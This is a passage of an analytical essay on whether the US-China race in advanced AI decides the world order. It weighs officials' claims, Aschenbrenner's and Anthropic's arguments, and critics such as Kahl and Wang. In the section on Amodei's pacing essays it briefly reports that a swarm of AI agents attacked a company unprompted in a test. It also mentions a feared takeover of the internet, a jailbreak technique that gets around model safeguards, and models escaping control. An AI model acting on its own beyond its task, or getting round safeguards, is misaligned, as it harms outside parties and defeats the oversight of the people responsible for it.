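# Does the US-China race in advanced AI decide the future? The case for generational stakes and the objections

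## What the claim says and what would have to be true

The AI race between the United States and China is the competition between the two countries' companies, governments and armed forces to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. American officials commonly describe it as a contest that one side will win, with consequences far outside the technology industry. Their fullest statement of this idea is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which is headed "Winning the Race". In its introduction, three of President Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that whoever builds the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They compared the contest to the space race and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency,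 went a little further in a statement that the law firm Katten reproduced, saying that the country "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power.

By September 2026 the language had grown shorter and stronger. On September 14 Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. He was answering the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, who had just called for slower development and better regulation, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Six days earlier Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said at an event held by Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and indicated that the large American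 defense budget would not protect the country. Bloomberg reported his remarks in *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, published in The Straits Times. In June he had made the point more mildly, calling a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

Bloomberg's reporter took Bessent's remarks to be aimed at Americans who object to large data centers near their homes, and Trump had warned in August that this backlash could give China the advantage. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The claim is therefore politically useful, which is a reason to check it but not to think it false. Many people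 outside government also accept it. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it, though its first example came from Wedbush Securities, a brokerage. But people who agree that winning matters may still disagree about what the winner gets.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the set changes with every major release. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, though writers set different thresholds. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require performance on a par with the most competent humans, while a few of the writers they cite say AGI already exists. A forecast of AGI is hard to interpret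 without knowing which threshold the forecaster used.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

The American government now uses almost the same word for AI in general. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order covers exactly the technologies in the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and that definition is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. So when Trump told Pacific leaders in November that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence",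 as reported in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he was talking about the existing AI industry, not a machine of the kind Bostrom described. Here, "superintelligence" means what Bostrom meant by it.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" also comes from Bostrom's book, where it means a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. A country might have such an advantage and decline to use it, and some historians' arguments about the brief American monopoly on the atomic bomb depend on whether that happened.

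Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of rules, that becomes very hard to reverse. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could impose it by force. It can also happen commercially, if enough of the world builds on one country's technology that changing supplier costs too much. The Action Plan focuses mostly on this commercial route. It aims to make American chips, models and applications "the gold standard for AI worldwide", and it describes open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download and alter) as strategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research.

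### Three sizes of stake

People who say the race decides the future may mean any of three things, and they often shift between them within a paragraph.

In the most modest version of the claim, the leader gains an ordinary advantage in wealth and arms. Its firms earn more, its laboratories discover more, and its forces have better software. A government would be negligent to ignore this advantage, but the country that trails can still defend itself, buy or copy much of what it lacks, and try again.

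The next possibility is a generation of leadership in setting rules. The obvious precedent is the United States after 1945, when it had the largest say in the institutions of world trade and finance and much of the world came to do business in dollars. Such a position shapes for decades what other countries can do. But it gives far less control than conquest, since the Soviet Union stayed largely outside the American system for more than forty years and China grew rich as part of it.

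The largest stake is that one country could permanently dominate the other. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn that anarchy into hierarchy. The losing country might keep its flag and its elections, but only for as long as the winner allowed it.

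This last outcome is quasi-existential, meaning that it falls short of human extinction yet would settle a country's political survival, or the world order, for generations. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A world in which everyone survives under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove would meet the second condition. Permanent Chinese dominance could therefore qualify, and so could permanent American dominance, since the definition concerns humanity's future regardless of which government ends it. The prefix "quasi-" is needed because the fall of one country does not by itself destroy humanity's potential, and an empire that lasts for a century and then breaks up is not permanent.

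On this scale, the official statements make different claims. The Action Plan's sentence about standards and benefits describes an ordinary advantage plus a period of rule-setting. That advantage depends on the size of an *ecosystem*, which is more about customers, suppliers and users than about who trains the most capable model. The plan's introduction does not mention AGI, and a later passage names slow adoption by large organizations as the main bottleneck at present. In a quotation at the front of the document, Trump goes further and speaks of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Bessent's remark goes furthest. Taken literally, it is true only if losing the race would mean permanent subjection. If China gained only wealth, better weapons or more say over technical standards, a great deal would still matter to the United States, including the defense budget he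 set aside. He may not have meant it literally, but the literal version is the one that would justify extraordinary measures, so it needs the most support.

### The five steps

The strong claim depends on five propositions: AI becomes powerful enough, a lead in AI turns into decisive power, the lead lasts long enough for its holder to use it, it matters greatly which country holds it, and racing improves the outcome at an acceptable risk. The first four describe the world, but the fifth is a judgment about policy, so someone can accept the first four and still reject it.

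There is much opinion about how powerful AI will become, but no settled evidence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that the predicted dates have since become much earlier. The strongest versions of the claim depend on an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. AI systems would first speed up the writing of better AI software, then the design of better chips, then their production at scale, with each gain contributing to the next. More than half of the respondents to the same survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Skeptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and manufacturing,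 and a survey of forecasts cannot settle this disagreement.

Turning a lead in AI into decisive power is harder than turning it into money, because China and the United States each have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. To dominate such a rival, a country would have to find its missile submarines and mobile launchers, build a missile defense that lets nothing through, or get its way without triggering retaliation. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could do the first two. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence were behind them.

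How long the lead must last depends on how fast the leader can turn it into power. Six months would mean little if the leader then needed ten years to rebuild its armed forces around the new technology, but might be ample if AI could disable a rival's defenses in weeks. Theft also shortens leads, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any advantage fleeting. Estimates of how many months China trails by therefore establish very little without an argument about how quickly the lead could become decisive.

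The claim that it matters who leads needs an argument, even though it may seem obvious to American or Chinese officials, because the stakes depend on how much better one country's lead would be than the other's. An American who thinks a Chinese-led order would be bad must also think an American-led one would be much better under whoever would actually control the systems at the time, which could be a president, an agency or a company.

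That difference feeds directly into whether racing is wise. To a first approximation, racing pays when

*q* × *D* > *r* × *V*

where *q* is the amount by which racing raises the chance that the better country leads, *D* is how much better its leadership would be, *r* is the chance of shared catastrophe that racing adds, and *V* is the value of everything such a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose racing raises the chance of American leadership by 20 percentage points, and the gap between the two kinds of leadership is worth half of all that a catastrophe would destroy. Then racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 10 points of catastrophic risk. These figures are invented, and people disagree wildly about the real ones, but the inequality shows where their disagreements sit. It also shows that raising the stakes does not automatically strengthen the case for speed. A superintelligence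 strong enough to give one country the world (a large *D*) is also the kind of system most likely to cause loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and can no longer be stopped (a larger *r*).

Each size of stake makes different demands on the five steps:

| Step | Ordinary advantage | A generation of rule-setting | Permanent dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
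| AI becomes powerful enough | Systems like today's, in wide use | Systems on which other countries come to depend | AGI at least, probably superintelligence |
| A lead turns into decisive power | Not needed; any gain in wealth or arms will do | Needed in a weak form: customers and influence over standards | Needed in full, even against nuclear-armed rivals |
| The lead lasts long enough | Gains last roughly as long as the lead | Years, until switching supplier becomes costly | Long enough to act once and lock in the result |
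| It matters which country holds it | As much as in any rivalry | Depends how far the two sets of rules would differ | Depends how differently the two would use unchecked power |
| Racing helps at an acceptable risk | Justifies only small added risks | Justifies more, though trade and bargaining can also win influence | Could justify large risks, but loss of control is also likeliest here |

The right-hand column is hard to satisfy because every entry has to be true at once. If each of the first four steps had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. A 24% chance of permanent subjection would still be an emergency for any government, but it is not a certainty, and evidence for the left-hand column, such as rising AI revenues or better targeting software, does little to raise that chance.

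### Four positions

People who disagree about these steps hold four broad views. The first is that whoever leads in advanced AI will decide the world order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have each put forward versions of this view. In its full form, it requires all five steps to be true.

A second group sees a long contest with no finish line, in which spreading AI through an economy and an army matters more than reaching some threshold first. Its members mostly doubt that a lead becomes decisive or lasts. The Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races* fits this view because it describes Chinese developers competing on other dimensions of progress.

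The third group thinks racing is itself the greatest danger. Rendall and colleagues belong to this group. They reject the last step precisely because they take superintelligence and decisive advantage seriously, and a race could end in war or loss of control as well as in defeat. Bessent has since acknowledged part of this worry, telling an audience in November that a new US-China dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

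The fourth view is that the race is largely a story told by people who gain from it, including companies that want public support and light regulation and officials who want a reason to grant both. Proponents of this view question whether China is running the same race, as the five steps assume. Rendall and colleagues lend them some support, judging that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

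## The case that the leader will decide the world order

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest version of this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He later founded an investment fund that bets on rapid AI progress, so he has a financial stake in his forecast. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He meant this fairly literally, and he explained his reasoning in enough detail for readers to see where it might fail.

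### From faster research to permanent rule

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. If it set them to work on weapons, they would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, an army repeating the twentieth century would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and soon after that to stealth. Production would also speed up once robots could do factory work, so the leader would soon produce more than its rival as well as invent more. He thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. An economy growing at 30% a year is about 14 times its original size after a decade, while one growing at 3% is about a third larger.

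Aschenbrenner's evidence that technology on this scale beats numbers is the Gulf War. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. It was dug in and at least equaled the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's strength, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, after more than five weeks of bombing. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a technical lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft, a lead he describes as short of godlike.

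The comparison depends on how much ordinary progress each year of lead represents. If superintelligence packs a century of research into a decade, each calendar year of lead equals about ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. But a six-month lead would equal only about five years, and a coalition five years ahead of Iraq would probably have had a much harder war. Aschenbrenner's further claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive therefore relies on a different premise, that an intelligence explosion would take the leader's systems from roughly human level to well beyond it within those months. The leader might then win before building much, by shutting down the other side's forces through hacking or by using small drone swarms to threaten the other side's leaders and their families.

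Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which makes the Gulf War a poor guide to a contest with China. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak in and sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. As a small early example, he cites the Iranian attack on Israel in 2024, in which the defenders stopped about 99% of 300 missiles. At that rate about three would still get through, and with nuclear warheads each could destroy a city. Deterrence specialists dispute whether any of these methods would work, and the whole argument is much weaker if they would not.

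The argument would also be much less urgent if China had no chance of reaching AGI. When he wrote, Aschenbrenner ranked Chinese models with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could "outbuild" the United States and steal what it lacked. Chinese firms could already make chips at 7 nanometers, the generation of Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used to train AI. They could compensate for weaker chips with more power stations and bigger data centers, since China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He estimated that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and he considered security at American laboratories so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or copy a finished model. But the Chinese Communist Party would first have to "wake up" to AGI and mobilize for it, which is a large condition.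 Aschenbrenner argued that Americans should plan as though it would. That is a sensible rule for planners, but it isn't evidence about Chinese policy.

Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that losing the race would be worse than losing an ordinary war because a dictatorship with advanced AI could make its rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. A robotic army programmed to obey one leader would remove that weakness, and AI surveillance with near-perfect lie detection could find opponents before they organized. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and open societies can correct their mistakes, so his argument does not depend on American values being superior. He also admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly even with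 superintelligence, but if it didn't, nobody would be able to remove it.

He also argues that a two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let the democracies pause during an intelligence explosion to make their systems safe, a point later writers took up. He doubts that a treaty would work instead, because either side could break out of it quickly and would fear that the other was about to.

### The argument in Washington

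Elsewhere in the series, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would end up running AGI development, as it had run the building of the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created to study how economic relations with China affect national security, proposed something close to that. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a standard closer to superintelligence. They wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the industry's supplies.

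The recommendation was more detailed about means than about reasons. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave Reuters two reasons at the time. He said the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that China was racing toward AGI. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American armed forces. His historical claim is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's, because a country can shift the balance of power without dominating anyone. His claim would also support many technology programs far smaller than a second Manhattan Project. Many people who study Chinese AI policy reject his statement that China was racing toward AGI.

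Technology executives have brought this conclusion to a wider public, usually without the argument for it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after the 2025 inauguration telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a letter setting out a five-point plan. Scale AI supplies training data to AI companies and works for the Pentagon. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay that opposed safety regulation.

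Anthropic's leaders gave more reasoning for this view. Their premise appears in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Amodei wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering, and able to put the equivalent of months of a person's work into designing a weapon or curing a disease. He asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses" inside a data center. If that is roughly right, export controls on chips limit how many such geniuses a rival can employ. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic before a Senate committee, accordingly described access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant factor within American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

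Another argument is that AI systems reflect the political system in which they are built. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its engineers wanted. If so, other countries would have a reason to care whose models they use even without military conflict.

### Anthropic's two futures

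Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, contrasts two versions of the year 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of American ones). It has also helped businesses and agencies in democratic countries adopt AI faster. American models are well ahead, much of the world uses them, and democracies write the rules. Anthropic thinks talks with China about safety would also go best in this future.

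In the second future, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese laboratories catch up with the help of American chips and perhaps take the lead, authoritarian governments shape the norms, and the best models automate repression on a large scale. Anthropic's summary describes the Party in this future as merely "competitive at the near-frontier". That would be enough to bring this future about, because the contest has four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience, by which the company means political stability during the economic upheaval. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, but concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

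Anthropic describes several ways better models could increase national power. The most direct is military. If a new model is better at finding software flaws or coordinating a drone swarm, a government can field it within weeks, whereas a new aircraft takes many years. The Chinese army has already bought commercial systems of this kind, including DeepSeek models that coordinate unmanned vehicles. Less directly, models that speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials would widen the lead in those fields too.

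A feedback loop in AI development underlies both. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which let it do more with the same compute. The loop speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research and the best models help build their successors. This is why Anthropic thinks an advantage in chips can turn into a lasting advantage in everything else, and why it calls for action now. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and believes the right policies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

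Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it wrongly suggests that one side will at some point have won for good, and it prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. A few paragraphs later, however, it calls global leadership "in large part a race for compute" and describes 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity" that will not stay open for long. Readers understandably took this to mean there was a deadline. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes the paper as presenting a geopolitical make-or-break question. One year can matter more than others in a contest that never ends, but the claim that 2026 is such a year needs its own evidence, and Anthropic mostly provides evidence that American companies currently have far more chips.

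Anthropic has an obvious stake in this. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and its rivals distill its products. The controls it favors would cost Nvidia sales in China but cost Anthropic very little. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is relevant to judging why the paper presents exactly two futures, one for each answer Congress might give to the company's requests. The paper's summary gives no probability for either. A third future, in which China trails by several months, sells many cheap models and sets almost no rules outside its borders, looks at least as likely as the second and is much closer to the present.

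### Why Amodei wants to slow down and stay ahead

In September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, which seems to clash with this program (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with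 authoritarian ones.

Yet he still sided with Bessent on China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" to America and everyone else. He argued that projects associated with the Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that if those risks did not materialize, the projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore concluded that any slowdown among democracies must be "limited by the lead" that their companies hold, a phrase quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026).

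The two halves fit together if one treats the lead as a budget. Put in symbols that Amodei does not use himself, a slowdown keeps the democracies ahead as long as

*s* < *L* + *c*

where *s* is the number of months by which pacing delays American companies, *L* is their present lead in months, and *c* is the further delay that new restrictions impose on Chinese ones. Anything that raises *c* pays for a longer slowdown. Amodei accordingly asked Washington, in the same essay, to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad, requests that Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, sets beside his call for restraint. To Amodei the chip controls are what make the restraint affordable.

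This is more a change in Amodei's emphasis than in his position. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if Americans slowed down "absolutely correct". His second essay, of November 30, kept the limit. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes him rejecting a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he had become more relaxed about how much room the limit left for precautions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now argued the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that he backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

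The delays Amodei has proposed look short compared with most estimates of the lead. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That wait would recur with every new model, so several of them could exceed a lead of half a year. However, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American releases. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six months longer to copy it. In that case, a delay of *s* months would shorten the lead by less than *s* months, and Amodei has more room for delay than he claims.

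A harder problem for Amodei is the assumption that only Chinese projects would be careless. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that American companies can hardly be "carefully preventing" a risk when they keep reporting incidents. The second objection is strong, because Amodei's own essay describes such incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had supplied some evidence on the first point in May. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards), a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But those figures mostly concern misuse by people, so they provide little evidence about whether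 a Chinese laboratory would notice a model escaping its control.

Beijing can refuse the third step of his plan. At a press conference two days after the first essay appeared, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei says that pacing the whole world will require cooperation with China. But he also wants to cut China's access to chips, so Beijing might conclude that cooperating would mean agreeing to stay behind.

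Investors did not see his restraint as a sacrifice. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that shares in Anthropic, now a listed company, were up about 8% in early trading on the news of the November essay.

### A single threshold or a widening gap

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic disagree about what a lead does, though they are often cited for the same conclusion. Aschenbrenner argues that whoever reaches superintelligence with a large enough lead can disarm everyone else, after which it hardly matters who came second or how widely the loser had spread AI through its factories. In Anthropic's account, the leader's advantage grows year by year through better research, more customers and faster adoption, with no single decisive date. A rival can still gain ground in one area while losing it in another.

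A gap widens, though, only if the leader moves faster than the follower, and being ahead does not guarantee that. Suppose AI lets American laboratories do 18 months' worth of research in a year while Chinese ones do 12. The gap then grows by six months every year. But if the Chinese laboratories can easily copy half of the American research and still do most of their own, the gap may not grow at all. Anthropic's compounding argument therefore depends on the success of its campaign against distillation and smuggling. Aschenbrenner's argument has a similar requirement, since he fears China will steal enough to catch up just before the threshold, but in his version the secrets would have to stay safe for only a couple of years.

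Different evidence would count against each of the two versions. Aschenbrenner's fails if AI progress turns out to be steady, or if missile submarines stay hidden. Anthropic's could survive both discoveries and still fail if followers keep catching up cheaply. The two versions also support different stakes. A compounding advantage leads quite naturally to a generation of rule-setting, but permanent dominance requires a further event that puts the leader's advantage beyond challenge. Amodei moves between the two. His company says there is no finish line, but he says that a Chinese lead would let China militarily dominate democracies, which seems to describe a finish line.

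People who hold this view also disagree about how the leader should use its power. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear technology. In a January 2026 essay, summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. An American who accepts the rest of the case still has to judge how much of that restraint democracies would keep in an emergency.

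### From a better model to military domination

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, answered Amodei's September essay the day after it appeared. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs drones and cyber defenses to match China's. But he rejects the jump from there to domination, which he calls "more asserted than demonstrated". He writes that competitive debaters would call this "an incomplete link chain": China is authoritarian, China might lead in AI, therefore China could dominate the democracies.

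His first complaint is that "lead" has no clear meaning. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He wants to know whether a given advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will survive the next release. He also objects that AI-driven drones don't appear because a model scored well. Somebody has to find the minerals, make the parts, train the engineers and get the machines to the battlefield. And he catches Amodei in what looks like an inconsistency. The same essay warns that advanced AI may escape human control, and then, when it comes to China, treats that AI as an obedient weapon. (Amodei has a partial defense here, since he says that the Chinese projects would first have to survive those risks.)

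The best answer to Bauschard starts from his own example. He says that China would gain a serious strategic advantage from a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure if American systems could neither detect nor counter the attack. Anthropic describes something close to that. Its Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them together into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party would for a time have been able to see flaws in American systems that their owners could not. Cyberattacks need no factories or minerals, so most of the missing links Bauschard lists do not apply. The Firefox result also shows that such an advantage shrinks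 once defenders get a similar model and can patch the flaws, so the argument is about a danger lasting a few months.

The industrial links matter for drones and missiles, but they limit the United States more than China. China already has an enormous manufacturing base and, as Anthropic notes, abundant cheap energy. If it also had the better models, it would have most of what Bauschard says a military power needs. If the United States had the better models, it would lack the same industrial support, at least until robots had rebuilt American industry. Bauschard's objection therefore weakens the claim that an American lead would be decisive more than it weakens Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead.

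A defender of the strong claim can also argue that even a small chance of permanent subjection would justify heavy spending on chips, security and defenses, without proof that the leader would dominate. That seems right, but it does not show that a lead in AI would bring domination. A country that had lost its power grid and half its air force to superhuman hackers could still launch missiles from submarines at sea. The case that the leader could overcome that threat still depends on the sensors, interceptors and mouse-sized drones Aschenbrenner describes, which do not yet exist.

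## The case that it is a long contest with no finish line

Bauschard's complaint that a lead in AI does not automatically lead to domination is common among people who study foreign policy. Many of them also think that the stakes are large, perhaps large enough to shape a generation, but that no single model or date will settle them. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden and now a professor at Stanford, argued this in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026).

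### Several fronts at once

Kahl argues that the United States and China are following different paths and competing on several fronts, and that a lead on one does not automatically carry over to the others. The fronts he lists are the most capable models, the chips and data centers that run them, influence over which technologies and standards the world uses, and the building of AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. American firms narrowly lead in models and control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute, against about 10% for Chinese firms. China is better placed to put AI into machines and to sell cheap systems abroad. He therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country leading in part of the field.

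He described what this might look like in the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). The United States would sell AI as a service to most of the world, and China would use AI to make things, which would widen the present division between American finance and Chinese manufacturing. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States.

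Trump's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, makes this outcome likelier in Kahl's view. It gives Chinese companies enough computing power to spread slightly weaker and cheaper AI while American firms keep the frontier. (Kahl served in the administration that introduced the strict chip controls, so he could hardly be expected to like the decision.)

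Kahl's premise does not establish his conclusion, however, because a lead that does not carry over *automatically* could still carry over in practice. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which JPMorganChase wrote for its clients, describes several links between the fronts: energy, which China has in abundance, limits how much hardware a country can run, and widely used models bring in data for training better ones. If these links are strong, one country could gradually pull ahead on every front.

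Kahl seems to accept this. He and Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the American government, counted five races in an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*: to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to bring it into the economy, to build the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should avoid. They warned that the United States could lose its global leadership, prosperity and military security if it lost the races other than innovation. Those losses would be very large even though the contest has no winner, but Kahl rules out that one breakthrough would cause them.

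Kahl also doubts that anyone knows what winning would mean. Matt Pottinger, Amodei's co-author, has written that the United States should contain China until its communist government collapses, as the Soviet one did. Kahl considers this infeasible and probably reckless, because China has about a fifth of the world's people and a competent government. He would settle for a United States that stays secure, prosperous and in control of its own decisions, which does not require beating China at anything in particular.

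### The doubt about decisive advantage

The contest could acquire a finish line if somebody built a superintelligence. In his annual letter, *2025 letter*, Wang (2025), a writer on Chinese technology, says he is skeptical of decisive strategic advantage, though not of AI. He argues that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years, so if an American laboratory reached superintelligence, the Chinese would probably follow soon after. Unless the advantage is "decisive immediately", he sees no obvious reason why the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. He wants Americans to talk about winning "the AI future", which to him includes more power stations, a revived manufacturing base and companies that know how to use the technology.

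In January 2026 Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quoted this argument at length in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* and added two conditions. He pointed out that it mattered enormously who built the atomic bomb first during the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. So whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon more powerful than nuclear weapons, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or competing for advantage.

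I find the second condition more useful because it doesn't require a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The two countries are not at war, and a government that gained a brief advantage would have to start a war, or credibly threaten one, to turn it into domination. But Aschenbrenner would point to a gap in Wang's argument. If a few months are enough to disarm a rival, a follower who catches up a few months later is too late. Wang acknowledges this with the word "immediately", but he doesn't argue that the advantage would be slow to work.

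### Diffusion and the rise of great powers

The historical theory behind much of this view comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that diffusion explains the rise and fall of leading economies better than invention does. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, an army and a state after its invention.

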